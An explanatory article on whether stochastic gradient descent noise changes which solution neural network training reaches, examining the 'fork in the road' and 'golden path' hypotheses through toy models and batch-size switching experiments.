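# Do noisy and noiseless training reach different minima? The fork-in-the-road and golden-path hypotheses

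## What does it mean to reach a different minimum?

Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) is the standard method for training neural networks. It adjusts a network's weights, the numbers that determine what the network computes, in many small steps. Each step uses only a small random batch of the training examples, so it is partly random. Under the "fork in the road" hypothesis, this randomness leads training to a different solution from the one that noiseless training would find. Under the "golden path" hypothesis, noisy and noiseless training follow the same route, and noise changes only how fast training moves along it and how much it scatters around it. Testing either hypothesis requires definitions of "noiseless" and "different".

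The loss L(w) measures how badly a network with weights w performs on some set of examples, for instance by its average squared error. The gradient ∇L(w) points in the direction in which the loss rises fastest, and its length is the slope in that direction. Gradient descent repeatedly moves the weights a short way in the opposite direction, w' = w − η∇L(w), where η is the step size, or learning rate. Gradient flow is the limit of gradient descent as η goes to zero, a smooth curve that obeys dw/dt = −∇L(w). People don't train real networks by gradient flow, but it is easier to prove theorems about than gradient descent.

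SGD replaces the exact gradient with the average gradient over a batch of B examples. That average is correct in expectation and off by a random error ξ at any given step:

w' = w − η(∇L(w) + ξ)

This error is the batch noise. It has mean zero and covariance Σ(w)/B, where Σ(w) is the covariance of the gradient from a single randomly drawn example. A batch four times as large has a quarter of the noise variance. The noise also depends on the weights. If the network fits every example exactly, each example's gradient is zero under squared error, so there is no noise at any batch size.

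The 1/B rule assumes that examples are drawn independently. *Stochastic Gradient Descent in the Saddle-to-Saddle Regime of Deep Linear Networks* (Corlouer, Semler and colleagues, 2026) derives the factor (N − B)/(B(N − 1)) for batches drawn without replacement from a fixed set of N examples. For batches of 500 from 50,000 examples, the two formulas differ by about one per cent. When B equals N, the factor is zero and SGD is the same as gradient descent.

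### Batch noise and step size

Gradient descent involves no randomness, but it does not follow gradient flow, because a finite step goes straight where the flow would curve. SGD therefore departs from gradient flow in two ways, through random batches and finite steps. Researchers often call both "SGD noise", which causes a lot of confusion.

Smith, Dherin and colleagues (2021), in *On the Origin of Implicit Regularization in Stochastic Gradient Descent*, pulled the two apart. They considered SGD that shuffles the training set and uses each example once per pass, and asked which smooth curve the average run stays close to. Their answer is gradient flow on a modified loss:

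L(w) + (η/4)‖∇L(w)‖² + (η/4m) Σₖ ‖∇Lₖ(w) − ∇L(w)‖²

Here Lₖ is the loss on the k-th of the m batches that make up one pass. The middle term penalizes steep regions. It comes from the finite step size, and gradient descent has it too. The last term penalizes regions where the gradient differs between batches, and it vanishes when one batch contains the whole training set. The result holds for the average over all batch orders, not for an individual run. It also requires ηN/B to be small, an assumption Smith and his co-authors call extreme.

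In the formula, shrinking the step size η removes both penalties, while enlarging the batch size B at fixed η removes only the one due to batch noise. An experiment meant to isolate the effect of batch noise should therefore hold η fixed and vary B.

Researchers usually measure the overall strength of the noise, though, by the ratio η/B. To see why, suppose we measure training time as t = η × (number of steps), so that gradient flow makes the same progress per unit of time whatever the step size. One unit of time then contains 1/η steps, and each step adds a random displacement with covariance η²Σ/B. The covariances of independent displacements add, so the total is (1/η) × η²Σ/B = (η/B)Σ. The pull of the gradient over the same period does not depend on η or B. *Three Factors Influencing Minima in SGD* (2017) is an early source for the ratio. *High-Dimensional Limit of Stochastic Gradient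 Flow via Dynamical Mean-Field Theory* (Nishiyama and Imaizumi, 2026) is one of the later papers that call it the "temperature", by analogy with physics, and its equations reduce to gradient flow at temperature zero. The ratio also explains the common rule of thumb that doubling both the batch size and the step size leaves the noise unchanged.

A model with one weight makes the rule and its limits visible. Let the loss be λw²/2, a bowl with curvature λ, and let the gradient from one example have variance σ². SGD with a constant step size never comes to rest in this bowl. It jitters around the bottom with variance

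(η/B) · σ² / (λ(2 − ηλ))

While ηλ is small, η and B matter only through their ratio. As ηλ approaches 2, the jitter grows without bound. Beyond 2, even noiseless gradient descent diverges, because each step lands farther from the bottom than it started. In a network with many weights, the corresponding limit on the step size is 2/λ for the direction of greatest curvature. Smith, Elsen and De (2020), in *On the Generalization Benefit of Noise in Stochastic Gradient Descent*, distinguish a noise-dominated regime, with small batches, where the ratio rule holds, from a curvature-dominated regime, with very large batches, where the step size can no longer grow in proportion to the batch size. The rule also changes for adaptive methods such as Adam, which rescale the step for each weight separately and are the usual choice for language models. *On the SDEs and Scaling Rules for Adaptive Gradient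 Algorithms* (2022) derives a square-root rule for these methods, under which a batch four times as large requires a step size twice as large.

Jitter can also make two runs look as if they have reached different minima. A noisy run stopped at an arbitrary moment is some way up the side of the bowl, so its loss is higher than that of a noiseless run in the same bowl. This difference is due to scatter, and briefly reducing the noise removes it. Vyas, Morwani and colleagues (2023) therefore bring two runs to the same noise level before comparing them in *Beyond Implicit Bias*, the paper that named the two hypotheses.

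### Which loss, and which exact gradient?

So far L has been the loss on "some set of examples", but L could be either the training loss or the population loss. The training loss is the average loss over a fixed set of N examples. The population loss is the expected loss over the whole distribution the examples come from, which is what the user of the network cares about.

In offline training, SGD passes many times over the same finite set. Its batch gradients scatter around the gradient of the training loss, so SGD descends the training loss. The population loss may stop falling, or rise, while the training loss keeps falling, which is called overfitting. In online training, SGD uses each example only once. Every batch is a fresh sample from the distribution, so its gradient is an unbiased estimate of the population gradient, and there is no fixed training set to overfit. The update rule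 is the same in both cases, but ∇L is the gradient of the training loss in offline training and of the population loss in online training.

In offline training, "noiseless" accordingly means using the exact gradient over the N training examples. This takes a lot of compute but is possible, because one can compute the gradient on all N examples before each step. Such a run has no batch noise, but any quirks in the choice of those N examples still affect every step in the same way.

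In online training, the exact gradient is an average over the data distribution, and nobody can compute it outside toy models with a known formula for the data. Experimenters use very large batches instead. Vyas and colleagues define noiseless gradient descent as the limit of ever larger batches, but they train with finite ones. Their comparison on a small language model uses batches of 64 sequences for the noisy run and 512 for the low-noise run, which reduces the gradient's variance eightfold at the same weights. Claims about what gradient descent would do in online training are therefore extrapolations from large batches to infinite ones.

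### Valleys instead of points

The word "minimum" suggests the bottom of a bowl, a single point with higher ground all around. For large networks this picture is wrong. Cooper (2018), in *The loss landscape of overparameterized neural networks*, proved that when a network has n weights and d training examples, with n larger than d, the settings with zero training loss generically form a smooth surface of dimension n − d, provided that there are any. The idea behind the proof is a count of equations. Fitting one example exactly, when the output is one number, imposes one equation on the weights. Each equation removes one dimension from the n available, so d of them leave n − d. A network with a million weights and 50,000 examples would have a 950,000-dimensional set of perfect fits. ("Generically" means possibly after an arbitrarily small change to the data, and the theorem needs a smooth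 activation function.)

A valley of minima is a connected set of weight settings that all share the lowest loss. Experiments suggest that all the perfect fits form one connected piece, though Cooper's theorem does not establish this. *Essentially No Barriers in Neural Network Energy Landscape* (2018) constructed curved paths between the weights of pairs of separately trained image classifiers. The loss stayed almost flat along these paths, although it rose along the straight line between the weights. Ordinary training seldom follows such paths. *Entropic Confinement and Mode Connectivity in Overparameterized Neural Networks* (2025) attributes this to curvature, which typically increases away from the endpoints, so that noise pushes SGD back toward them.

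The loss is the same everywhere within a valley, so where training ends up depends on the starting point, the step size, and perhaps the batch noise. Implicit bias is a tendency to reach some solutions rather than others that comes from the training algorithm and not from the loss. Noise is one possible source of implicit bias, but noiseless training has implicit biases too.

### Equal loss, equal predictions, equal weights

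Two runs can end in the same place in three different senses.

The weakest criterion for reaching the same minimum is equal loss, which compares a single number and can hide large differences. For example, two classifiers that are each right on 90% of inputs but make no errors in common have the same accuracy, yet they disagree on a fifth of all inputs.

A stricter sense is that the two networks give the same outputs for the same inputs. For models that output probabilities, Vyas and colleagues measure how far apart the outputs are with the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the two sets of probabilities, averaged over test inputs. If one model assigns probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 to three classes and another assigns 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the distance is 0.2. A distance of zero is an unrealistic standard, because two runs with identical settings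 but different random starting weights also disagree somewhat. The useful comparison is whether a noisy and a quiet run differ by more than two quiet runs do.

The strictest sense is equal weights. It implies the other two, but without corrections it is nearly useless for testing whether training found "the same" solution, because different weights can compute exactly the same function. The smallest example is a network with two weights that multiplies its input by u and then by v, where the correct output is the input itself. The loss is then ½(uv − 1)², up to a constant factor, so every pair with u·v = 1 is a perfect solution, such as (1, 1), (2, ½) or (10, 0.1). These pairs all compute the same function, and they lie on a curve that forms the floor of a valley in the loss.

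They do differ in sharpness, which is how steeply the loss curves around a point. The usual measures are the largest eigenvalue and the trace (the sum of the eigenvalues) of the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss. On the curve u·v = 1, the Hessian has eigenvalue zero along the valley and u² + v² across it, so the two measures agree. The sharpness is 2 at (1, 1) and about 100 at (10, 0.1). By the stability limit given earlier, gradient descent with a step size above 0.02 cannot settle at the second point. This limit does not depend on batching.

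Gradient flow also favors particular solutions on this curve. It keeps u² − v² constant, so the starting point determines the endpoint. From (0.1, 0.1) it goes to (1, 1), the flattest solution, and from (2, 0) it goes to roughly (2.06, 0.49). Deeper versions behave similarly. In *Deep linear networks for regression are implicitly regularized towards flat minima*, Marion and Chizat (2024) studied networks that only multiply their input by a chain of matrices, on regression problems where all the best solutions compute the same function. They proved that, for two standard kinds of starting weights, gradient flow without noise ends at a solution whose sharpness is within a constant factor of the lowest possible.

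The example carries over to practical networks. Many use rectified linear units, which are neurons that output zero for a negative input and the input itself for a positive one. Multiplying the weights into such a neuron by a positive number α and dividing the weights out of it by α does not change what the network computes. Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues (2017) used this in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets* to show that, for almost any minimum of a network with one hidden layer of these units, there is another minimum that computes the same function but has an arbitrarily large top Hessian eigenvalue. A difference in sharpness between two runs therefore shows that their weights differ, but is not by itself evidence that their predictions differ.

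The order of the neurons within a layer is also arbitrary, so swapping two of them together with their incoming and outgoing weights does not change the output. A layer of ten neurons has 3,628,800 orderings. *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (2025) points out that such swaps create separate copies of a minimum but do not by themselves join them into a valley. *Not all solutions are created equal* (2026) notes that if a neuron's outgoing weights are zero, its incoming weights can take any values without affecting the output. Vyas and colleagues cite permutations and dead neurons among their reasons for stating the golden path hypothesis in terms of loss and predictions rather than weights.

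Zero training loss fixes a network's outputs on the N training inputs but not elsewhere, so one valley of the training loss can contain functions that behave quite differently on new data. Minimizing the population loss constrains predictions much more. Under squared error, if the network can represent the best possible predictor, all networks that minimize the population loss make the same predictions on practically all inputs from the distribution, even if their weights differ. This is one reason to expect noise to matter more when data are reused. But it does not show that noise is harmless in online training, because real runs stop well before the lowest possible loss, and two networks with the same loss above the minimum can make different errors.

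## What do the two hypotheses claim?

Vyas and colleagues proposed the two hypotheses in a preprint in June 2023 and revised them for the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) in 2024. Earlier research, mostly on offline training, had generally found that small batches and large steps lead to better networks. Large language models are trained on most of their text only once, and Vyas and colleagues wanted to know whether noise still helps in that setting.

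If there is a fork in the road, noisy and noiseless training reach different solutions. In a helpful fork, the noisy run ends up with the lower loss, for instance because noise moved it out of a poor local minimum. In a harmful fork, the noiseless run finds the better solution, and the noisy run never reaches it. On a golden path, both runs follow the same route, but scatter slightly raises the noisy run's loss at every point.

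"Better" here means a lower loss on new data. In offline training, both branches of a fork can have a training loss of zero.

### Reducing the noise midway

Comparing final losses cannot separate a harmful fork from the golden path, because the noisy run has the higher loss in both cases. Vyas and colleagues therefore start a noisy run and a quiet run, raise the noisy run's batch size to that of the quiet run partway through, and continue both. The scenarios have different consequences after the switch:

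| Scenario | Loss of the formerly noisy run | Distance between its predictions and the quiet run's, at equal loss |
|---|---|---|
| Helpful fork | Ends up below the quiet run's curve | Stays larger than the distance between two quiet runs |
| Harmful fork | Stays above the quiet run's curve | Stays larger than the distance between two quiet runs |
| Golden path | Drops quickly, then follows the quiet run's curve, perhaps with a delay | Shrinks to the distance between two quiet runs |

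The delay accounts for any slowdown caused by noise. If a noisy run takes 3,000 steps to get as far as the quiet run got in 2,000, it should follow the quiet run's curve 1,000 steps late. Allowing a delay also makes the loss test easier to pass. Most loss curves are smooth and nearly flat late in training, so a sideways shift can make many pairs of curves line up over a short stretch.

In the preprint, Vyas and colleagues expect that the switch would not change the loss curve much in a harmful fork. This expectation is too strong, because reducing the noise removes the loss due to scatter whether or not there was a fork. A sudden drop is therefore weak evidence for the golden path. Where the curve goes afterwards and whether the two runs' predictions converge matter more. In their discussion of predictions, Vyas and colleagues do allow that the loss may improve in a fork, but they expect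 the distance between the two runs' predictions to stay high.

The result also depends on when the switch happens. If the two routes separate only after 10,000 steps, a switch at 5,000 steps will make them look like a golden path even though they fork later.

### Where the claim applies

Vyas and colleagues regard the helpful fork as the typical case in offline training and claim a golden path only for online training. In their conference slides, they add the qualification "for natural settings".

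The claim about online training is not trivial. Fresh data remove overfitting, so noise can't help by preventing it, but noise could still affect which of the loss's many valleys and local minima training reaches. Biasing training toward certain solutions can also still help. In one of the paper's online experiments, weight decay, which steadily shrinks the weights, lowered the test loss.

They do not define "natural". In practice it means settings like the ones they tested, which were two image classifiers and a small language model on standard data. Without a definition, the hypothesis is hard to refute, since its defenders could call any counterexample unnatural. But the hypothesis needs some such qualification, because one can construct online problems with a fork, as an example below shows.

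### The preprint and the conference version

The two versions of the paper make different claims. In the preprint, "SGD noise" includes the effects of small batches and large steps, and the noiseless limit is gradient flow on the population loss. There, a fork means that SGD and gradient flow find "qualitatively distinct minima". In the conference version, Vyas and colleagues count only batch noise, take gradient descent as the noiseless limit, and refer to distinct functions rather than distinct minima.

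The preprint therefore claims more than the conference version. It implies that runs with different step sizes also follow the same path, if training time is measured as step size times number of steps. This is not exactly true even in a noiseless bowl. With curvature 1 and a step size of 0.1, ten steps of gradient descent multiply the weight by 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.35, while gradient flow over the same time multiplies it by e⁻¹, or about 0.37. The larger step makes faster progress here, although the preprint treats gradient flow as the ideal. The preprint does mention an edge case in which a smaller step size slows convergence. Large steps can have much bigger effects in neural networks, and the conference version makes no claim about those effects.

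The change from minima to functions matters at least as much. In the earlier example of a network that multiplies its input by u and then by v, (1, 1) and (2, ½) are both perfect solutions. If a noisy run ended at one and a noiseless run at the other, they would have reached different minima but learned the same function. This would be a fork in the road under the preprint's wording but a golden path under the conference version's. Evidence that small batches lead to flatter minima therefore does not refute the conference version unless the predictions differ too, although researchers often cite it against the idea that noise is harmless.

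### Why the hypothesis leaves out the weights

Both versions of the paper make claims about loss curves and functions but not about weights. Vyas and colleagues cite permutations, dead neurons, and "structural differences" that come from the training algorithm.

*Model Merging* (2026) gives the number of equivalent arrangements of a network's neurons as the product of the factorials of its hidden layer widths, so a network with two hidden layers of ten neurons has about 13 trillion. Two networks that learned the same function from different random starting weights will usually have different arrangements, and can be far apart in weight space for that reason alone. Vyas and colleagues could not have avoided this problem, because their main point of comparison is the distance between two quiet runs with different starting weights.

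Starting both runs from the same weights would help, but their weights could still differ systematically. Under gradient descent with step size η, the sharpness (the top Hessian eigenvalue) tends to rise to about 2/η, the stability limit, and then hover there, a regime called the edge of stability. According to the theory in *SGD at the Edge of Stability* (2026), SGD settles at a lower sharpness, and the gap is inversely proportional to the batch size B. In an experiment with a fully connected network, 5,000 small photographs and a stability limit of 200, the gap shrank somewhat faster, roughly as B^−1.27. Runs with different batch sizes can therefore end at measurably different weights whether or not their predictions differ.

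### The simplest golden path

The bowl from the previous section, with loss L = ½λw², shows the golden path in its purest form. One step of SGD is

w' = (1 − ηλ)w − ηξ

where the batch noise ξ has mean zero and variance σ²/B. Averaged over many noisy runs, the last term disappears, and the mean weight shrinks by the factor 1 − ηλ at every step. A noiseless run shrinks by the same factor. If both start from the same weight, the mean of the noisy runs equals the noiseless run at every step.

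The runs scatter around this mean with a variance V, which changes from step to step according to

V' = (1 − ηλ)²V + η²σ²/B

Each step shrinks the old scatter and adds new scatter. The two effects balance when V equals the jitter variance given earlier, (η/B)σ²/(λ(2 − ηλ)). *Large Diffusion Models Need More Than EMA* (2026) proves that the weight's distribution is then exactly normal if the noise is normal.

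The expected loss of a noisy run is the loss of the noiseless run plus ½λV. Once the scatter has settled, the excess is

ησ² / (2B(2 − ηλ))

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2019) derived this formula in *Which Algorithmic Choices Matter at Which Batch Sizes?* for a bowl with many weights, which they used as a simple model of online training. The formula also shows that, as long as ηλ is below 1, a larger step size brings the run to the bottom sooner but leaves it with more excess loss.

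With η = 0.1, λ = 1 and σ² = 1, the lasting excess is 0.1/3.8, or about 0.026, for a batch of one and about 0.003 for a batch of eight. If a run has settled at the higher level and the batch size then rises from one to eight, the surplus of 0.023 is multiplied by 0.9² = 0.81 at each step. Less than 0.003 of it remains after ten steps and less than 0.0004 after twenty, which is the sudden drop expected under the golden path hypothesis.

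The drop is slower in directions with less curvature. If the curvature is 0.01 instead of 1, the factor is 0.998, and the surplus takes about 350 steps to halve. A real network has directions with very different curvatures, so it can lose some of its scatter at once and some only much later. The bowl also does not reproduce the delay, because noise does not slow the mean in it. If noise slows a real network, the cause must be something that a bowl with constant noise leaves out.

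Theorem 2.1 of the conference version extends the result to any number of weights. The loss is wᵀHw, where H is a matrix without negative eigenvalues, and the noise is Gaussian with the same variance in every direction and at every point. Two SGD runs start from the same weights and use the same schedule of step sizes, but one has more noise. Then two things hold at every step:

- The mean weights of both runs equal the weights of noiseless gradient descent.
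- The expected loss of the noisier run is at least as high as that of the other.

In the proof, the weights after t steps equal the noiseless run's weights plus a weighted sum of all past noise terms. The loss then splits into three parts: the noiseless run's loss, a term that combines the noiseless run with the noise and averages to zero, and a term that depends only on the noise and grows in proportion to its variance.

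Neural networks violate each of the main assumptions. In a quadratic loss, the gradient is linear in the weights, so the average gradient over a set of runs equals the gradient at their mean weights. This equality fails when the curvature varies, and the spread of the runs can then push their mean off the noiseless path. When the curvature is negative in some direction, as at a saddle point, spread in that direction lowers the expected loss instead of raising it.

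*A view of mini-batch SGD via generating functions* (2022) compares constant noise with the noise that comes from sampling batches, again for quadratic losses. On average, SGD follows gradient descent in both cases. Constant noise leaves a lasting excess loss without affecting the rate of convergence. Sampling noise fades as the loss goes to zero, but it does affect the rate, and if it is strong enough, SGD does not converge at all, which makes a fork possible.

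### The simplest fork

Wu, Ma and E (2018), in *How SGD Selects the Global Minima in Over-parameterized Learning*, give an example with one weight x and two training examples. The losses on the two examples are

f₁(x) = min{x², 0.1(x − 1)²} and f₂(x) = min{x², 1.9(x − 1)²}

and the training loss is their average. It is zero at x = 0 and at x = 1. Near x = 0 the average is x², and near x = 1 it is (x − 1)², so the curvature is 2 at both minima.

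With a step size of 0.7, each step of gradient descent multiplies the displacement from a nearby minimum by 1 − 0.7 × 2 = −0.4. Each step crosses the minimum but lands closer to it, so a run that starts near x = 1 converges there.

SGD with a batch of one picks f₁ or f₂ at random for each step. Near x = 0 the two functions are identical, so the choice makes no difference. Near x = 1 their curvatures are 0.2 and 3.8. A step on f₁ multiplies the displacement from the minimum by 0.86, and a step on f₂ multiplies it by −1.66. One step of each kind therefore multiplies the distance by about 1.43, which is growth of roughly 20% per step. A run that starts 0.00001 away from x = 1 typically takes about sixty steps to leave the basin. In the simulations of Wu and colleagues, SGD always left x = 1 in this way and converged to x = 0.

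One might read this as noise leading SGD from a sharp minimum to a flat one, but the two minima are equally sharp. They differ in what Wu and colleagues call non-uniformity, which in this example is the standard deviation s of the curvature across training examples. It is 0 at x = 0 and 1.8 at x = 1. If a is the average curvature, SGD with a batch of one is stable at a minimum when

(1 − ηa)² + η²s² ≤ 1

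The left side is the factor by which the mean squared distance to the minimum changes per step. At x = 1 with η = 0.7, it is about 1.75. Wu and colleagues print the curvatures at half their true values, but their value for s is correct. With a step size below about 0.55, SGD is also stable at x = 1, and the fork disappears. Gradient descent is stable there up to a step size of 1, so this fork appears only with both batch noise and a fairly large step size.

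In the networks that Wu and colleagues trained, non-uniformity and sharpness were strongly correlated, so minima that were stable for SGD also tended to be flat. The theory does not imply this correlation. *Does SGD Seek Flatness or Sharpness?* (2026) analyzes a model in which SGD, unlike full-batch gradient descent, is biased toward the minima where gradients fluctuate least between batches. This bias can lead SGD to a sharper solution, depending on how the label noise is distributed across the outputs.

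The example also shows why it is not enough for the mean of the noisy runs to follow the noiseless run. While the runs are still close to x = 1, each step multiplies their mean displacement from it by −0.4, exactly as in gradient descent, so the mean displacement shrinks toward zero. But the mean squared displacement grows by 75% per step. The runs move away from x = 1 in both directions, and their displacements cancel in the mean.

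If the batch size rises from one to two after SGD has reached x = 0, the run stays there. The noise is gone, because a batch of two contains the whole training set, but its removal does not send the run back to x = 1. If a run of gradient descent is approaching x = 1 and switches to batches of one, however, it moves to x = 0. Noise added late can therefore erase the difference between the two routes, so reducing the noise of a noisy run is a better test for a fork than adding noise to a noiseless one.

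Wu and colleagues also found such escapes in a real network. They used gradient descent with a step size of 0.1 to fit pictures of clothing, including 200 with random labels, and reached a minimum with a non-uniformity of 51.7. In their theory, SGD can be stable only up to a non-uniformity of roughly √B/η, which is 10 for batches of one, 20 for batches of four and 100 for batches of 100. When they switched to SGD at the same step size, the runs with batches of one and four left the minimum, and the run with batches of 100 stayed.

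That experiment was offline, but the two-example problem does not depend on reusing data. Suppose the data distribution consists of these two examples, each with probability one half. Then ½(f₁ + f₂) is the population loss, each fresh sample is f₁ or f₂ at random, and online SGD with a batch size of one moves away from x = 1 as before. The golden path hypothesis therefore cannot be true of every online problem, so it has to be an empirical claim about the problems people actually train networks on.

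### A different wording

Corlouer and colleagues define the golden path differently in their review of earlier research. Under their definition, gradient descent never has a higher population loss than SGD when both start from the same weights and train online. This resembles a remark in the preprint that gradient flow would be the best method for online training if computation were free.

Such an inequality gives much less information about the path, because it rules out helpful forks but not harmful ones. In a harmful fork, noise takes the run to a different and worse solution, and gradient descent can have the lower loss throughout. The inequality then holds even though the two runs have learned different functions.

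A shared path does not guarantee the inequality either. The golden path hypothesis allows noise to change the speed of training, and noise can speed up the escape from a saddle point. SGD could then have the lower loss for a while on the same path.

Later in their paper, Corlouer and colleagues state the hypothesis more strongly, saying that noise in online training affects neither generalization nor the function that training selects. This matches the conference version of Vyas and colleagues' paper. The difference matters because a lower loss from larger batches after the same number of steps supports the inequality, but would be expected from either a harmful fork or a golden path.

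## What did the experiments that named the hypotheses find?

Vyas and colleagues trained each of their three networks both online, on fresh data, and offline, on a smaller set of examples:

| Network | Optimizer and step size | Fresh data | Reused data |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, an image classifier | SGD with momentum, 0.025 | CIFAR-5m, 5 million computer-generated pictures in ten classes | 50,000 of these pictures |
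| ConvNeXt-T, a newer image classifier | AdamW, 0.0001 and falling | ImageNet, a large set of photographs, ten passes | A tenth of ImageNet, 128,000 photographs |
| GPT-2-small, a language model with 124 million weights | Adam, 0.0006 | C4, a collection of web text | About 100 million tokens of C4 |

With momentum, each step also includes a sum of earlier gradients in which older ones count less. AdamW is Adam with weight decay. Each training example for the language model is a sequence of 2,048 tokens, where a token is a word or part of a word.

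The ImageNet runs only approximate online training, because the network sees every photograph ten times. Vyas and colleagues imitated fresh data by cropping and mirroring the photographs at random, so that no two appearances were quite alike. The evidence about online training therefore comes mainly from CIFAR-5m and C4.

The language model runs were short, lasting 4,800 steps. With batches of 512 sequences, that is about 5 billion tokens, or 40 per weight. With batches of 64, it is about 630 million tokens, or five per weight.

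### Loss at equal numbers of steps

These comparisons used the same step size for every batch size, so the differences come from batch noise. With reused data, large batches lowered the test loss faster at first but leveled off at a higher loss than small batches. With fresh data, large batches had the lower loss throughout. Each curve averages at least four runs.

The offline curves stayed close to the online ones for most of training and separated only when the offline curves leveled off. So the advantage of small batches appeared late, once the network had little left to learn from its limited data.

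By any given step, a run with larger batches has repeated its data more often, which complicates the comparison because repetition usually increases overfitting. With batches of 512 sequences, a run goes through 100 million tokens in about 95 steps, compared with about 760 steps for batches of 64. But for C4, Vyas and colleagues plotted the early-stopping loss, which leaves out any rise after the best point, and the large-batch runs were still worse.

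In an appendix, Vyas and colleagues replotted the CIFAR-5m curves against the number of examples instead of steps, and larger batches then did worse with both fresh and reused data. After the same number of examples, a run with batches of 32 has taken sixteen times as many steps as one with batches of 512.

A more recent experiment shows both effects. In *When Do Larger Batches Help Scale LLM Reinforcement Learning?*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a language model on mathematics problems by rewarding correct answers. When they doubled the batch size without changing the step size, the model needed about a sixth fewer steps to reach a target score, but 67% more samples. They consider it inappropriate to judge efficiency at equal steps, because the run with the larger batch has used more data.

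For testing the two hypotheses, though, it is right to compare runs at the same number of steps. At a fixed step size, noiseless gradient descent has a definite position after each step, and the question is whether noisy runs pass through the same positions. In online training, the extra examples in a large batch affect the run only by making the gradient more accurate. If a more accurate gradient gives a lower loss at every step, noise did not help. This doesn't mean that people should use large batches, since each step then takes more compute.

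Larger batches are not always worse for the same number of examples, either. *On the Role of Batch Size in Stochastic Conditional Gradient Methods* (2026) includes runs of another 124-million-weight language model on 1.3 billion tokens, with the step size tuned separately for each batch size. The final loss was 3.43 with batches of 64, 3.37 with 256 and 3.65 with 4,096. Very small batches end with a higher loss because of noise, and very large ones because they leave too few steps.

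### Is the result trivial?

Vyas and colleagues respond to the objection that the online result was inevitable because fresh data leave nothing to overfit. By this reasoning, they reply, no form of regularization (any measure that steers training toward simpler or more robust solutions) should help in online training. Yet weight decay, a form of regularization, lowered the test loss in their online runs on CIFAR-5m.

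The reply shows that the objection is hasty, but the reply is weaker than it looks, because weight decay could have lowered the loss by speeding up training, without steering it toward a different kind of solution. Networks like ResNet-18 contain normalization layers, which rescale their inputs to a standard size. Multiplying the weights before such a layer by a constant barely affects the output, but a step of a given length changes small weights proportionally more than large ones. By shrinking the weights, weight decay therefore acts partly like a larger step size.

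Even without overfitting, noise can affect where a run ends up, for example by helping it escape saddle points or poor local minima, so the result isn't trivial. In these runs, any such benefit was too small to outweigh the harm from the noise.

### Raising the batch size midway

The loss curves are evidence against a helpful fork in online training. To rule out a harmful one as well, Vyas and colleagues used the switching test from the previous section. They trained GPT-2-small on C4 with batches of 64 for 2,880 steps, 60% of the run, and then raised the batch size to 512 without changing the step size. The loss dropped sharply and then followed the curve of a run that had used batches of 512 from the start, shifted to the right by some number of steps.

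Switching at other points in the C4 run gave the same result, as did switching with ConvNeXt-T on ImageNet. After the drop, the loss kept falling along the large-batch curve instead of settling above it. This, rather than the drop itself, counts against a harmful fork.

Vyas and colleagues also tried the reverse, lowering the batch size on C4 from 512 to 64 after 960 steps. The loss rose at once and then followed a shifted copy of the small-batch curve. In the preprint, they suggest that the added noise undoes some of the run's progress. This result fits a golden path, but it would also fit a fork like the one in the two-example problem.

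#### Where the delay comes from

The quadratic bowl does not reproduce this delay. A likely cause is the optimizer, Adam, which divides each weight's step by the recent typical size of that weight's gradient. More noise makes this size larger, so each step moves the weight less in the useful direction.

*Is your batch size the problem?* (2025) analyzes a simpler relative of Adam that uses only the sign of each gradient, so every weight moves up or down by the same amount. Suppose the true gradient for some weight is a tenth of the standard deviation of normally distributed noise. The sign is then right in 54% of steps and wrong in 46%, so the weight's net progress is 8% of the distance it moves. With a batch eight times as large, the sign is right in 61% of steps and the net progress is 22%, so the weight advances almost three times as fast. With plain SGD, by contrast, early progress depends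 mainly on the number of steps. The paper's experiments with artificial noise show this difference between the two methods.

This would explain why the runs on C4 and ImageNet, which used Adam and AdamW, needed a shift. On CIFAR-5m, which used SGD, Vyas and colleagues report that one of the two switches in batch size needed no shift. It was the increase according to the figure's caption, but the decrease according to the main text. In the preprint, they describe a shift in every experiment that reduced the noise, including those on CIFAR-5m. So the optimizer is a plausible explanation, but these runs don't establish it.

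#### Later switching experiments

At the time of the switch, the noisy GPT-2-small run had seen only about 380 million tokens, or three per weight, so the test could not detect a later fork. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Fast Catch-Up, Late Switching*, have since repeated the loss comparison with larger models and much longer runs:

- A model with 0.5 billion weights trained on C4 for 100,000 steps. The batch size rose from 512 to 1,024, 2,048 or 4,096 sequences after 25,000 steps.
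- A model with 1 billion weights trained on about 400 billion tokens. The batch size rose from 640 to 1,280 or 2,560 sequences after 50, 200 or 300 billion tokens.
- A model with 1.1 billion weights trained on about a trillion tokens. The batch size rose from 1,024 to 2,048 sequences after 300 or 600 billion tokens.

Every time, the loss quickly joined the curve of the run that had used the larger batch from the start. In another run of the 1-billion-weight model, the batch size rose in three stages, and the loss caught up after each one. Wang and colleagues call this the fast catch-up effect. The effect held approximately when the step size decayed over the run, as is common in practice.

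The first of these experiments matches the original most closely. Its sequences were 256 tokens long, so its batches of 512 to 4,096 sequences cover the same range in tokens as the original's batches of 64 to 512 sequences of 2,048 tokens. In the 1.1-billion-weight model, however, even the smaller batch held up to 8 million tokens, about eight times as many as the larger batch of Vyas and colleagues. That run extends the result to long training but not to small batches.

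Wang and colleagues describe no shift, although they trained with AdamW. This may be because they switched later, when the loss curve is almost flat and a delay of a few thousand steps is hard to see.

They explain the effect with a formula for online SGD in linear regression. Up to constant factors, the loss above the lowest possible value at training time t is

t^(−s) + ησ² ∫₀ᵗ K(t − τ)/b(τ) dτ, with K(t) = (t + 1)^(−(2 − 1/β))

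The first term is what noiseless training would still have left to learn, and it shrinks more slowly on harder tasks, which have a smaller s. The integral adds up the noise from all earlier times τ, where b(τ) is the batch size at that time, σ² is the variance of the label noise, and K is the share of the old noise that still affects the loss. β describes how quickly the curvature falls off from the steepest direction to the flattest.

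If the batch size increases during training, the gap to the large-batch run shrinks as δ^(−(1 − 1/β)), where δ is the time since the increase. With β = 2, δ must grow a hundredfold for the gap to shrink tenfold. This is much slower than the exponential decay in a bowl with one weight, because scatter in the flat directions decays slowly. The catch-up still looks fast on hard tasks because the large-batch run's own loss falls even more slowly.

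The first term doesn't contain the batch size, so in linear regression noisy and noiseless runs make the same progress by construction and differ only in their scatter. The formula therefore explains how fast runs catch up if they follow a golden path, but it cannot show that neural networks follow one.

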